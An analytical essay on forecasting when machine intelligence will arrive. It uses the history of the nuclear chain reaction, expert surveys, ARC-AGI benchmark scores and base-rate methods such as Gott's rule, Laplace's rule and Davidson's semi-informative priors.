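In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". (Meher-Homji, who quotes the remark, dates it to around 1930.) The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and realized that Rutherford would be wrong if some element released more than one neutron for each one it absorbed, because it could then sustain a chain reaction. Szilard patented the idea in 1934, but for about five years he knew exactly what property he needed without knowing whether any element had it. In January 1939 two chemists in Berlin published evidence that they had split uranium.

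Yudkowsky argues in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that even insiders can think a technology is distant or impossible shortly before it arrives. In 1939, he writes, Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before Fermi oversaw the first one.

The story comes from Szilard, who recalled that Fermi described a chain reaction as a remote possibility and, when their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, said ten per cent. Yudkowsky has the number right but leaves out the timing. Fermi gave his estimate early in 1939, before anyone had established whether splitting uranium released spare neutrons. By the spring, teams in New York and Paris had found that it did, and Fermi was on one of them.

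Physicists then had a quantity to follow, the multiplication factor:

k = neutrons in one generation / neutrons in the generation before

The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In 1941 Fermi's team built a test pile of uranium and graphite and measured k at 0.87. Fermi later recalled that this was bad but gave them a firm starting point, because they now knew they had to gain another 0.13. They tried to do so with purer materials and better arrangements of the uranium. On 2 December 1942 a pile in Chicago reached a k above 1.

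The feasibility of a bomb remained in doubt for longer. In 1939 Niels Bohr thought that separating enough of the rare isotope uranium-235 would take the industry of an entire country. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that about a kilogram might be enough for a bomb. Their estimate was too low, but it changed what the British government thought was possible.

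Yudkowsky is right that eminent people can disagree until quite late. But anyone who could have followed the neutron multiplication factor, k, from 1941 despite wartime secrecy would have known far more about the coming reactor than someone who asked famous physicists for their opinions at the start of 1939. Fission could surprise people in 1938 because no earlier discovery had given them a reason to measure k. By 1942 the main uncertainty was how long it would take to purify enough graphite and uranium.

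### What researchers think is missing from AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, call the two kinds of uncertainty insight and grind. People are fairly good at predicting how long grind will take, even for creative work such as making a video game, but they are bad at predicting insight. Mathematicians, for example, seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. AI may be even harder to predict, because mathematicians can at least write down the statement they want to prove.

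Many researchers think AI needs new insights. In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is good evidence of what 475 people, mostly academics, believed at the time. It provides little evidence about when AGI will arrive, since somebody could answer "unlikely" whether they thought the field needed one modest addition or a completely new start.

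They also disagree about what the missing insight is. LeCun wants systems that learn a model of the world and plan with it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that developers need to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI programs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an "age of research". His main complaint was that models generalise far worse than people do. He expected a system that learns like a human to arrive in five to 20 years.

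None of these is a presumptive anomaly in Constant's sense. Aerodynamicists broadly agreed about the speed of sound and what happened near it. AI has no accepted theory from which to calculate that language models will fail at a particular task, so each critic relies on a judgement about what present systems do badly, and such judgements can quickly go out of date. Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He was writing about reliability and reasoning rather than commercial success, but the title would have been a poor forecast of the next four years.

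The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is unusually open about this problem in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He thinks the main missing ability is continual learning, which means picking up skills on the job from experience and feedback, as a new employee does. A biologist told him that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this would be easy to train for. Patel argues that people are valuable because nobody has to build them a training programme for every such task in every laboratory.

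But he also says that if someone had shown him Gemini 3 (Google's leading model of late 2025) in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. Researchers kept overcoming what he had taken for the last obstacles, including general understanding and reasoning, and each time the work turned out to require other abilities too. He expects that by 2030 they will have made great progress on continual learning and that other abilities will again be missing.

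Patel defends moving the goalposts in this way, and he is right that people should revise a definition that turns out to be too narrow. But a forecaster can use a list of missing abilities to measure how much progress remains only if the list is complete, and Patel's experience suggests that nobody can write a complete one in advance. In 1941 Fermi's team needed to raise k by 0.13. If closing that gap had revealed two more of unknown size, k would have been much less useful for forecasting.

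### Byrnes's case for a late surprise

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that there might be very little warning, even for people looking for it. He believes that large language models will never, for example, start a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He expects somebody to find a different kind of AI that learns roughly the way the human brain does, and that this AI will go from seemingly irrelevant to far beyond human ability within two years.

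Byrnes points to the brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as one general learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. Its design has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes that also describes the rest of the body. Human brains have changed little since our ancestors hunted on the savannah, yet they have since produced farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found.

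He guesses that it will need less than a thousandth of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4. A thousandth would be about 2 × 10²² operations, which is less than GPT-3 took. Ten H100 chips at full speed could do that many in a little over three weeks. If he is right, a chart of the largest training runs is almost useless for predicting when the new method will arrive, and tens of thousands of groups could afford to use it.

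Byrnes argues that nobody would notice the new method until late. Language models become useful long before they can do everything a person can, because they learn by imitating human writing. A system that learned like a brain would have to learn from scratch. Byrnes compares it with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it well past that level takes only a little more.

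Language models make the new method even harder to notice. While language models are better at everything it can do, few people will buy it or pay attention to it. By the time it can do something that impresses them, its inventors will have done most of the research. Byrnes puts the remainder at between nothing and 30 person-years, whereas he says *AI 2027* puts it at millions. In the meantime, the existing charts would keep rising, or level off, for reasons unrelated to the new method. Charts of time horizons would give no more warning of it than charts of heat loss in electronic valves gave of what replaced the valves.

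He said in 2025 that the new paradigm was probably five to 25 years away, and that nobody really knew. He chose the lower figure partly because language models had gone from nonexistent in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. This is also a kind of extrapolation, though he doesn't rely on it much.

Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies seldom wait years for somebody to have an idea that was already within reach. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a superhuman system would come first. Byrnes replies that some obstacle would have to let that version do impressive work and then keep it below superhuman level through hundreds of person-years of research, and he can't think of one.

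His readers raised a number of objections. One said that the argument was incoherent, since it uses the brain, which is messier than a language model, to show that something simpler than a language model must exist. Byrnes does have an answer to this, because a short genome can build a complicated organ. But a short description need not be easy to find. Others pointed out that several newer designs for language models match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale and that no much better algorithm is close at hand. (Or, as somebody replied, all the designs may share the same flaw.)

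Byrnes also drew criticism for guessing that a single gaming card could run a human-level system at human speed. A brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections. If each takes one byte to store, they would fill about 3,000 cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Equating a connection with a byte is crude, so this doesn't refute him, but a factor of 3,000 is large enough to need an explanation.

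One reader argued that machine intelligence may arrive early because computation is now cheap. A training run of 3 × 10²³ operations, perhaps as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025. Researchers who could never have afforded experiments on this scale now can, so they have a better chance of finding a method that produces machine intelligence with that much computation, if one exists. But the reader thought this alone shouldn't raise anyone's probability of machine intelligence in the next ten years above about 25 per cent.

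The weakest step in Byrnes's argument is the one from "relevant" to "superhuman", which rests mostly on his sense of how brains work. AlphaZero is weaker evidence for this step than it seems. An earlier version taught itself Go from scratch and within three days overtook the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. But the match against Lee was in March 2016, more than a year before DeepMind announced the self-taught version, so people who followed Go already knew that computers had become formidable. Go also has exact rules and a winner, which lets a program play millions of games against itself quickly. A system learning to run a company would have to wait much longer to see the results of its decisions.

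Patel agrees that something basic is missing but expects it to come gradually. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model could learn from examples in its prompt, and developers were still improving that ability five years later. He thinks continual learning will develop the same way, that a rival will soon copy the first version, and that human-level learning will come perhaps five to ten years after that. Byrnes and Patel could see the same modest first demonstration and draw opposite conclusions about how soon machine intelligence would arrive.

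They do agree that language models are unlikely to discover the new method by themselves. Patel finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. A commenter on his essay answered that the models would only have to speed up ordinary research. If continual learning is ten to 20 years away at the present pace, and AI systems can do nearly all the coding and analyse experiments within a few years, the last five to 15 years might shrink to one to three. The commenter's position is more convincing, because speeding up research takes much less ability than replacing researchers.

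### Progress without understanding

Forecasts of this kind assume that people have to understand intelligence before they can build it, and the history of AI casts doubt on that assumption. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had tried to build their knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped at first. In the long run, general methods of search and learning that could use more computing power performed far better, and the built-in knowledge often hindered progress. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, which disappointed people who had tried to capture how a grandmaster thinks.

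Progress in explaining how people play chess would have been the wrong basis for forecasting when machines would play it well. Similarly, language models began to write grammatical sentences before linguists had settled how people produce them.

Engineers have often found better designs by testing them, without predicting which would work. Meher-Homji describes how Lester Pelton tested 30 to 40 bucket designs for a water wheel in the late 1870s and noticed that one worked much better when the jet struck it at the side instead of the centre. He didn't need to predict this, because he had an instrument that measured each wheel's power.

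But Sutton's lesson is easy to overstate. He argued against building in human knowledge of particular subjects, but people still had to invent the general methods of learning. He also doesn't think that scaling up language models is enough. In a 2025 interview he called them a dead end because they imitate what people have written instead of learning from experience. Still, the lesson suggests that we may need to understand how to train a system rather than how the finished system thinks, and progress on training is at least easier to test.

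Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain was another way around the problem. Yudkowsky recalls asking him why he kept talking about modelling the brain, and says Kurzweil answered, in effect, that it meant people didn't have to understand intelligence. Yudkowsky objected that copying something without understanding it is always the hardest way to build it, and compared the plan to early flying machines with feathers and a beak.

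Copying the brain does have an advantage as a basis for forecasting, though. It replaces the need for new insights with steady work, or "grind", and progress can be measured by counting the brain regions modeled. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil says that the researcher Lloyd Watts had already built working models of more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing. Watts's software could pick out one speaker against background noise, which other speech recognition programs of the time could not do. Armstrong and Sotala consider plans to scan and simulate a whole brain to be among the few that make a convincing case that the work ahead is grind.

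A forecaster who looked only at how many brain regions had working models would still have missed almost everything that happened in AI after 2012. But Kurzweil left himself an alternative in the same essay, where he says that neural networks and other self-organising methods can behave in complex ways that their designers can't predict. That is a fair description of what came next.

### ARC-AGI as a gauge

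François Chollet has proposed a way to measure the missing ability without first explaining it. In a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill by supplying enough training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. His test, now called ARC-AGI, consists of small puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers should help little.

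For several years the test behaved as Chollet had hoped. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5 per cent in 2024, after an enormous increase in computing power. The people running the ARC Prize competition took this as a sign that the field needed new ideas. In September 2024 o1-preview scored about 20 per cent, and in December an early version of its successor, o3, reached 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 with far more computation. (The version of o3 that OpenAI later released did considerably worse.)

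The gauge responded to a change of method after hardly responding to scale, which is strong evidence that it measured something worth measuring. It was much less useful as a warning, because it stayed close to zero for four years and then rose most of the way in about three months. Somebody who looked at it in the summer of 2024 would have seen no sign that a shift was near.

The third version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It replaces the puzzles with small interactive games without instructions, and it rewards systems that work out what to do as efficiently as people do. Humans can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation has published the following results for the leading systems:

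| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's context-management features | 99.9% |

The last two scores are from the same model on the same day. The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the fair comparison with other systems. The difference between the two scores suggests that much of what the model lacked was a good way to keep track of what it had already seen, which software around the model could supply.

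Most of the gap between people and machines on this test closed in under six months, though the score of 0.5 per cent in March had seemed to suggest that only a new paradigm could close it. The foundation says it isn't claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, so either the test leaves out something important or the score came partly from preparation for this kind of test. Developers have good reason to train for a well-known test, and Patel's essay quotes the researcher Beren Millidge's remark that companies spend billions of dollars paying experts to write questions and example answers aimed at specific abilities.

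Forecasters can also extrapolate the scores, although this approach was meant to replace extrapolation. An S-curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent, fitted to the scores for March and July, would have predicted between 60 and 68 per cent for 3 September, depending on which day in March is used for the first score. The actual score was 62.7 per cent. With only two points to fit, some of that accuracy must be luck. But once a test of understanding produces regular scores, people will extrapolate them, and they will then need a threshold and a bridging claim, as other forecasters who extrapolate do.

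### The record of expert dates

People who work on AI might be able to sense how close they are to human-level AI, even if nobody can measure understanding directly. Armstrong and Sotala tested this with a collection of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Ninety-five gave a date for human-level AI, which Armstrong reduced to a single year. These dates were often 50 years apart.

"How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" examines two popular explanations of how people choose a date for AI's arrival. One is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. This theory did badly, since only 12 of the 55 predictions for which life expectancy could be estimated fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The other is that forecasters always predict AI in about 20 years. This had some support, since 21 of 62 expert predictions fell between 16 and 25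 years ahead.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed. The comparison with non-experts is invalid because it rested on a spreadsheet error, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported in 2016 and both researchers acknowledged. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at the prediction as showing who was an expert.

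The comparison with failed predictions is also weaker than it sounds. There were only 15 failed predictions, and they were bound to be mostly short-range, since a forecast made in 1980 could have failed by 2012 only if it predicted AI in less than 32 years. Until machine intelligence exists, every prediction of its date has either failed or not yet come due.

The wide disagreement remains, and there is a good explanation for it. Armstrong and Sotala draw on research into when expert judgement can be trusted, and one of the most important conditions is prompt feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether she was right, but someone who predicts human-level AI in 20 years may never find out during their career, and so gets little practice at improving. In 1939, by contrast, an experiment corrected Fermi's opinion within weeks.

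### When understanding gives warning

The jet engine and the chain reaction suggest that people can track progress in understanding before a technology arrives, once they know from an accepted theory which quantity matters and what value it must reach. Until then, they mostly recognise the decisive insight in hindsight. Szilard knew what he was looking for in 1934, but this didn't help him predict the discovery of fission.

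AI is closer to 1934 than to 1941, because scaling laws don't specify how low a model's error must fall for machine intelligence. Chollet, Sutskever, Patel and Byrnes have different theories, but all complain that present systems learn new things less efficiently than people. A forecaster could reasonably track how much data and computation a system needs to learn an unfamiliar job, paying particular attention to small, obscure systems that need much less than language models do. Byrnes would expect the first signs to appear in such systems, long before anyone made money from them.

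Learning efficiency could also fail as a gauge. The commenter who answered Patel suggested that AI systems might need a thousand times as much experience as a person and still learn new jobs faster, because tens of thousands of copies could gather the experience at once and share it. Machine intelligence might then arrive while AI still learned much less efficiently than people, much as aircraft flew without ever matching the efficiency of birds. The commenter adds that this approach wouldn't work for everything, since nobody can send a thousand copies to fight a thousand different wars.

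## Putting a probability on a discovery nobody can describe

Forecasters can calculate the odds of a discovery without knowing anything about its content, as long as they know how long researchers have been looking for it and make one extra assumption. This lets them estimate the probability of machine intelligence even though nobody can count the ideas that might lead to it.

### Odds from the length of the wait

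Let a be the number of years since the last paradigm shift of the relevant size, and T the total number of years between that shift and the next. Assume that today is an ordinary moment, equally likely to fall anywhere in that interval. The fraction of the interval that has already passed, a/T, is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The next shift comes within t more years if T is no more than a + t, which means that a/T is at least a/(a + t). The chance of this is

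1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

So if *a* years have passed without the shift, it has a 50 per cent chance of coming within the next *a* years and a 25 per cent chance of coming within the next *a*/3 years.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published this rule, a precise form of Lindy's law, in 1993. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, says that Gott first used it in 1969, on a visit to the Berlin Wall. The wall was eight years old, so the rule gave even odds that it would last between 2.7 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

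Scott Alexander used the rule in a May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten to argue against people who think machine intelligence must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. The transformer was nine years old, so he gave a 25 per cent chance of another shift that big within three years. Modern deep learning was sixteen years old, so he gave the same chance of a shift on that scale within about five years. His essay on sigmoids, also on Astral Codex Ten, uses the rule to estimate when a trend will end. If AI's current trend began in 2019, it is seven years old, and its chance of ending within two more years is 2/9, or 22 per cent.

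Alexander says there that a process will continue "on average" for about as long as it already has. This is actually the median, as he says in the next paragraph. The average wait under Gott's rule is infinite, because very long waits remain too likely. A nine-year wait, for example, still has a 1 per cent chance of lasting at least another 891 years.

The wording matters because, as Ord shows, no single distribution can make both the median and the average remaining wait always equal the time elapsed. If the average is to equal the elapsed time a, the chance of still waiting after t more years must be (a/(a + t))² instead of a/(a + t). The seven-year trend would then have a 40 per cent chance of ending within two years, nearly twice Alexander's figure.

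### Old dogs and recent paradigms

The physicist Carlton Caves thinks Gott's argument proves much less than it seems to. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he accepts that if you come across something at a random moment, you have an even chance of being in the first half of its life. But he says this holds only before you know its age, and that once you do, you should use whatever you know about how long such things usually last.

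Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living to twice its age. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live that long, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott refused, and all six dogs had died by 2008.

Gott's rule has had successes too. On the day his paper appeared, 44 plays were running on and off Broadway. His 95 per cent range for how much longer each would run went from 1/39 of its current age to 39 times that age, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 fell inside it. Ord explains how the rule can do well on a group and badly on its members. If you guessed on each of a person's birthdays that they would live as long again, about half of your guesses across a whole population would be too high and half too low. But most would be far off, because you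 would expect babies to die within months and 80-year-olds to reach 160.

Caves would allow the rule only when nobody can identify a natural time scale. AI paradigms only partly meet that condition. They have no equivalent of a dog's lifespan, but Alexander's list of landmarks shows a gap of 43 years, then gaps of seven, five and two. The rule uses none of these gaps, only the time since the last landmark. It also gives absurd results just after a shift. When the transformer was one day old, the rule would have implied even odds of another discovery as big by the following day.

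The choice of landmark makes an enormous difference. These are the odds as of 2026:

| Last shift of the relevant size | Wait so far | 25% chance within | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 83% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 38% |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 14% |

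Alexander chose the transformer because sceptics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong there. His argument is therefore a fair reply to them, but it is weaker against someone who thinks machine intelligence needs a new idea as fundamental as the multi-layer network.

A shift as big as the transformer might still not be enough for machine intelligence. If only one in three such shifts would be enough, the 25 per cent chance of a shift within three years becomes about an 8 per cent chance of a sufficient one.

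### From sunrises to AI

Laplace reached almost the same rule in the early nineteenth century by a different route. He imagined repeated trials with a constant but unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance was equally likely at the start. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (n + 2)

This is his rule of succession. Under it, the estimated odds in any one year fall as the wait gets longer. The actual hazard rate, meaning the chance that the event happens in the next year if it hasn't happened yet, may have been constant. Ord compares this to watching a radioactive atom of unknown type. The longer the atom survives, the more likely it is to be one of the stable kinds, though it doesn't become more stable as you watch it. Similarly, a long wait for a new paradigm doesn't mean researchers are getting worse at looking for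 one.

Before he extended Cotra's model, Tom Davidson applied Laplace's rule to AI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He counted each year since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, as a trial. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/66, and the chance by the end of 2036 was 20 per cent. Gott's rule gives 16/80, which is also 20 per cent.

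Davidson didn't trust this number. Before any trials have taken place, Laplace's rule gives a 50 per cent chance of success on the first one. Somebody using it in 1956 would have put the probability of machine intelligence at 50 per cent within a year and 91 per cent within ten years. If each trial lasted a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure would rise to 99 per cent, though nothing about AI would have changed.

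His solution was to choose a more sensible first-trial probability. Suppose it is 1/N. In the simplest version of his framework, the chance of success within t more years after n failed years is

t / (N − 1 + n + t)

This is Gott's rule with N − 1 imaginary years of failure added to the wait. Laplace's rule, with N = 2, adds one year. Davidson's central choice of N = 300 adds 299, which lowers the chance of machine intelligence by 2036 from 20 per cent to 4 per cent.

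To choose N, he looked at how long comparable projects have taken. In an example with invented numbers, 25 per cent of hard computer science problems are solved within 20 years, so 20/(N − 1 + 20) must equal a quarter, and N is 61. He also found 11 real examples of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, with a median completion time of 75 years. That would make N about 76, but the examples leave out projects that never succeeded. He also considered how rarely new technologies transform work and society. He settled on a range for N from 100 to 1,000, and called all of his arguments for it fairly weak.

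### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Suppose a field has a hazard rate of 3 per cent a year. Its chance of a breakthrough within ten years is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26 per cent

If research effort doubles after five years and the hazard rate doubles with it, the chance becomes

1 − 0.97⁵ × 0.94⁵ = 37 per cent

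Davidson therefore tried two other kinds of trial. In one, a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total number of researcher-years spent on AI so far. In the other, it is a fixed percentage increase in the computation used to develop the largest systems. He expected both to grow quickly, which would fit more trials into the years before 2036. These were his results for the chance of machine intelligence by then:

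| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, with the clock starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his overall estimate, he gave each kind of trial an initial weight of 30 per cent and put the remaining 10 per cent on machine intelligence being impossible. This gave a probability of about 8 per cent that it would arrive by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. Other inputs that he found plausible gave between 1 and 18 per cent by 2036. These figures show what the method implied in 2021. His later extension of Cotra's model used a different method and gave a much earlier median, 2043.

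Alexander's odds also change if we measure the wait in research effort instead of years. Suppose research effort has doubled every three years since the transformer. If researchers did one unit of work in the first three years, they did two in the next three and four in the three after that, for a total of seven. They will do eight in the coming three years. Gott's rule then gives a chance of 8/15, or 53 per cent, of another shift as big within three years, compared with 25 per cent when we count calendar years. This is why Alexander thinks the next paradigm will probably come sooner than Lindy's law predicts, and calls the law a "useful upper bound" on the wait.

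But it is an upper bound only if effort grows at least as fast as ideas get harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence from Bloom and his co-authors that research productivity has fallen in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Unlike Gott's rule for effort, Davidson's method allows for some of this decline, because a 1 per cent increase in total researcher-years takes one more researcher-year when the total is 100 and a hundred more when it is 10,000.

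The effect could be large. Suppose that research effort in the earlier field with a 3 per cent hazard rate stays constant while research productivity halves every 13 years, the rate that Bloom's work suggests for other fields. If the hazard rate falls in step, the chance that a breakthrough ever happens is 43 per cent. Nobody knows whether major discoveries in AI get harder at a similar rate, but the example shows how much Alexander's argument depends on effort continuing to grow.

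### When AI does some of the research

Research effort could grow much faster if AI systems supplied it. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong this feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in human researchers or computing power. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of AI capability. Those points would have to roughly double the effective amount of research, which means each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

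Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent per index point. They get this figure by spreading a fourfold gain evenly over 16 points. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain. If the engineers were only twice as productive, the figure would be 4.4 per cent.

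This is some evidence that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration, but the average gain over 16 points may differ greatly from the gain over the latest few. If productivity had doubled over the last four points, the recent gain would be 19 per cent per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has probably been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The speed of progress would not settle the question either. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can also be rapid without such feedback.

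The feedback doesn't have to be self-sustaining to affect a forecast of a paradigm shift. If AI only doubles the effective amount of research, a hazard rate of 3 per cent could become 6 per cent. Whether AI helps with the right kind of research matters more. Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems may become good at improving algorithms against a benchmark but remain much less useful for major breakthroughs, such as a way for models to learn efficiently in new environments. Patel and Byrnes think a similar ability is missing.

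Suppose a project's time is split equally between experimental work and original thinking. If AI made the experimental work instantaneous, the project would go only twice as fast. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. Choosing what to try next is at least part of original thinking, so I expect AI to raise the hazard rate for new paradigms, though by less than it speeds up coding.

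### How far the odds can take a forecaster

These methods are most useful as a check on extreme confidence. To give machine intelligence less than a 1 per cent chance by 2036, somebody using Davidson's calendar-year formula in 2021 would have needed an N of more than 1,500, which means believing that researchers in 1956 faced an even chance of failing for the next 1,500 years. Gott's rule gives a 90 per cent chance of a shift within ten years only if the last one of that size happened about 13 months ago. Anyone more confident than this needs specific evidence, of the kind that Fermi had by late 1942.

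The methods can't supply that evidence or make much use of it. Davidson deliberately left out any evidence of how close AI systems were to machine intelligence. In 2021 he expected this to make his near-term odds too high, because the best systems were nowhere near it. It now probably makes them too low. If 2026 ends without machine intelligence, his calendar-year formula will put the chance by 2036 at 2.6 per cent, down from 4.2 per cent at the end of 2020. The formula counts those six years only as failures, although language models learned to program and do advanced mathematics during them.
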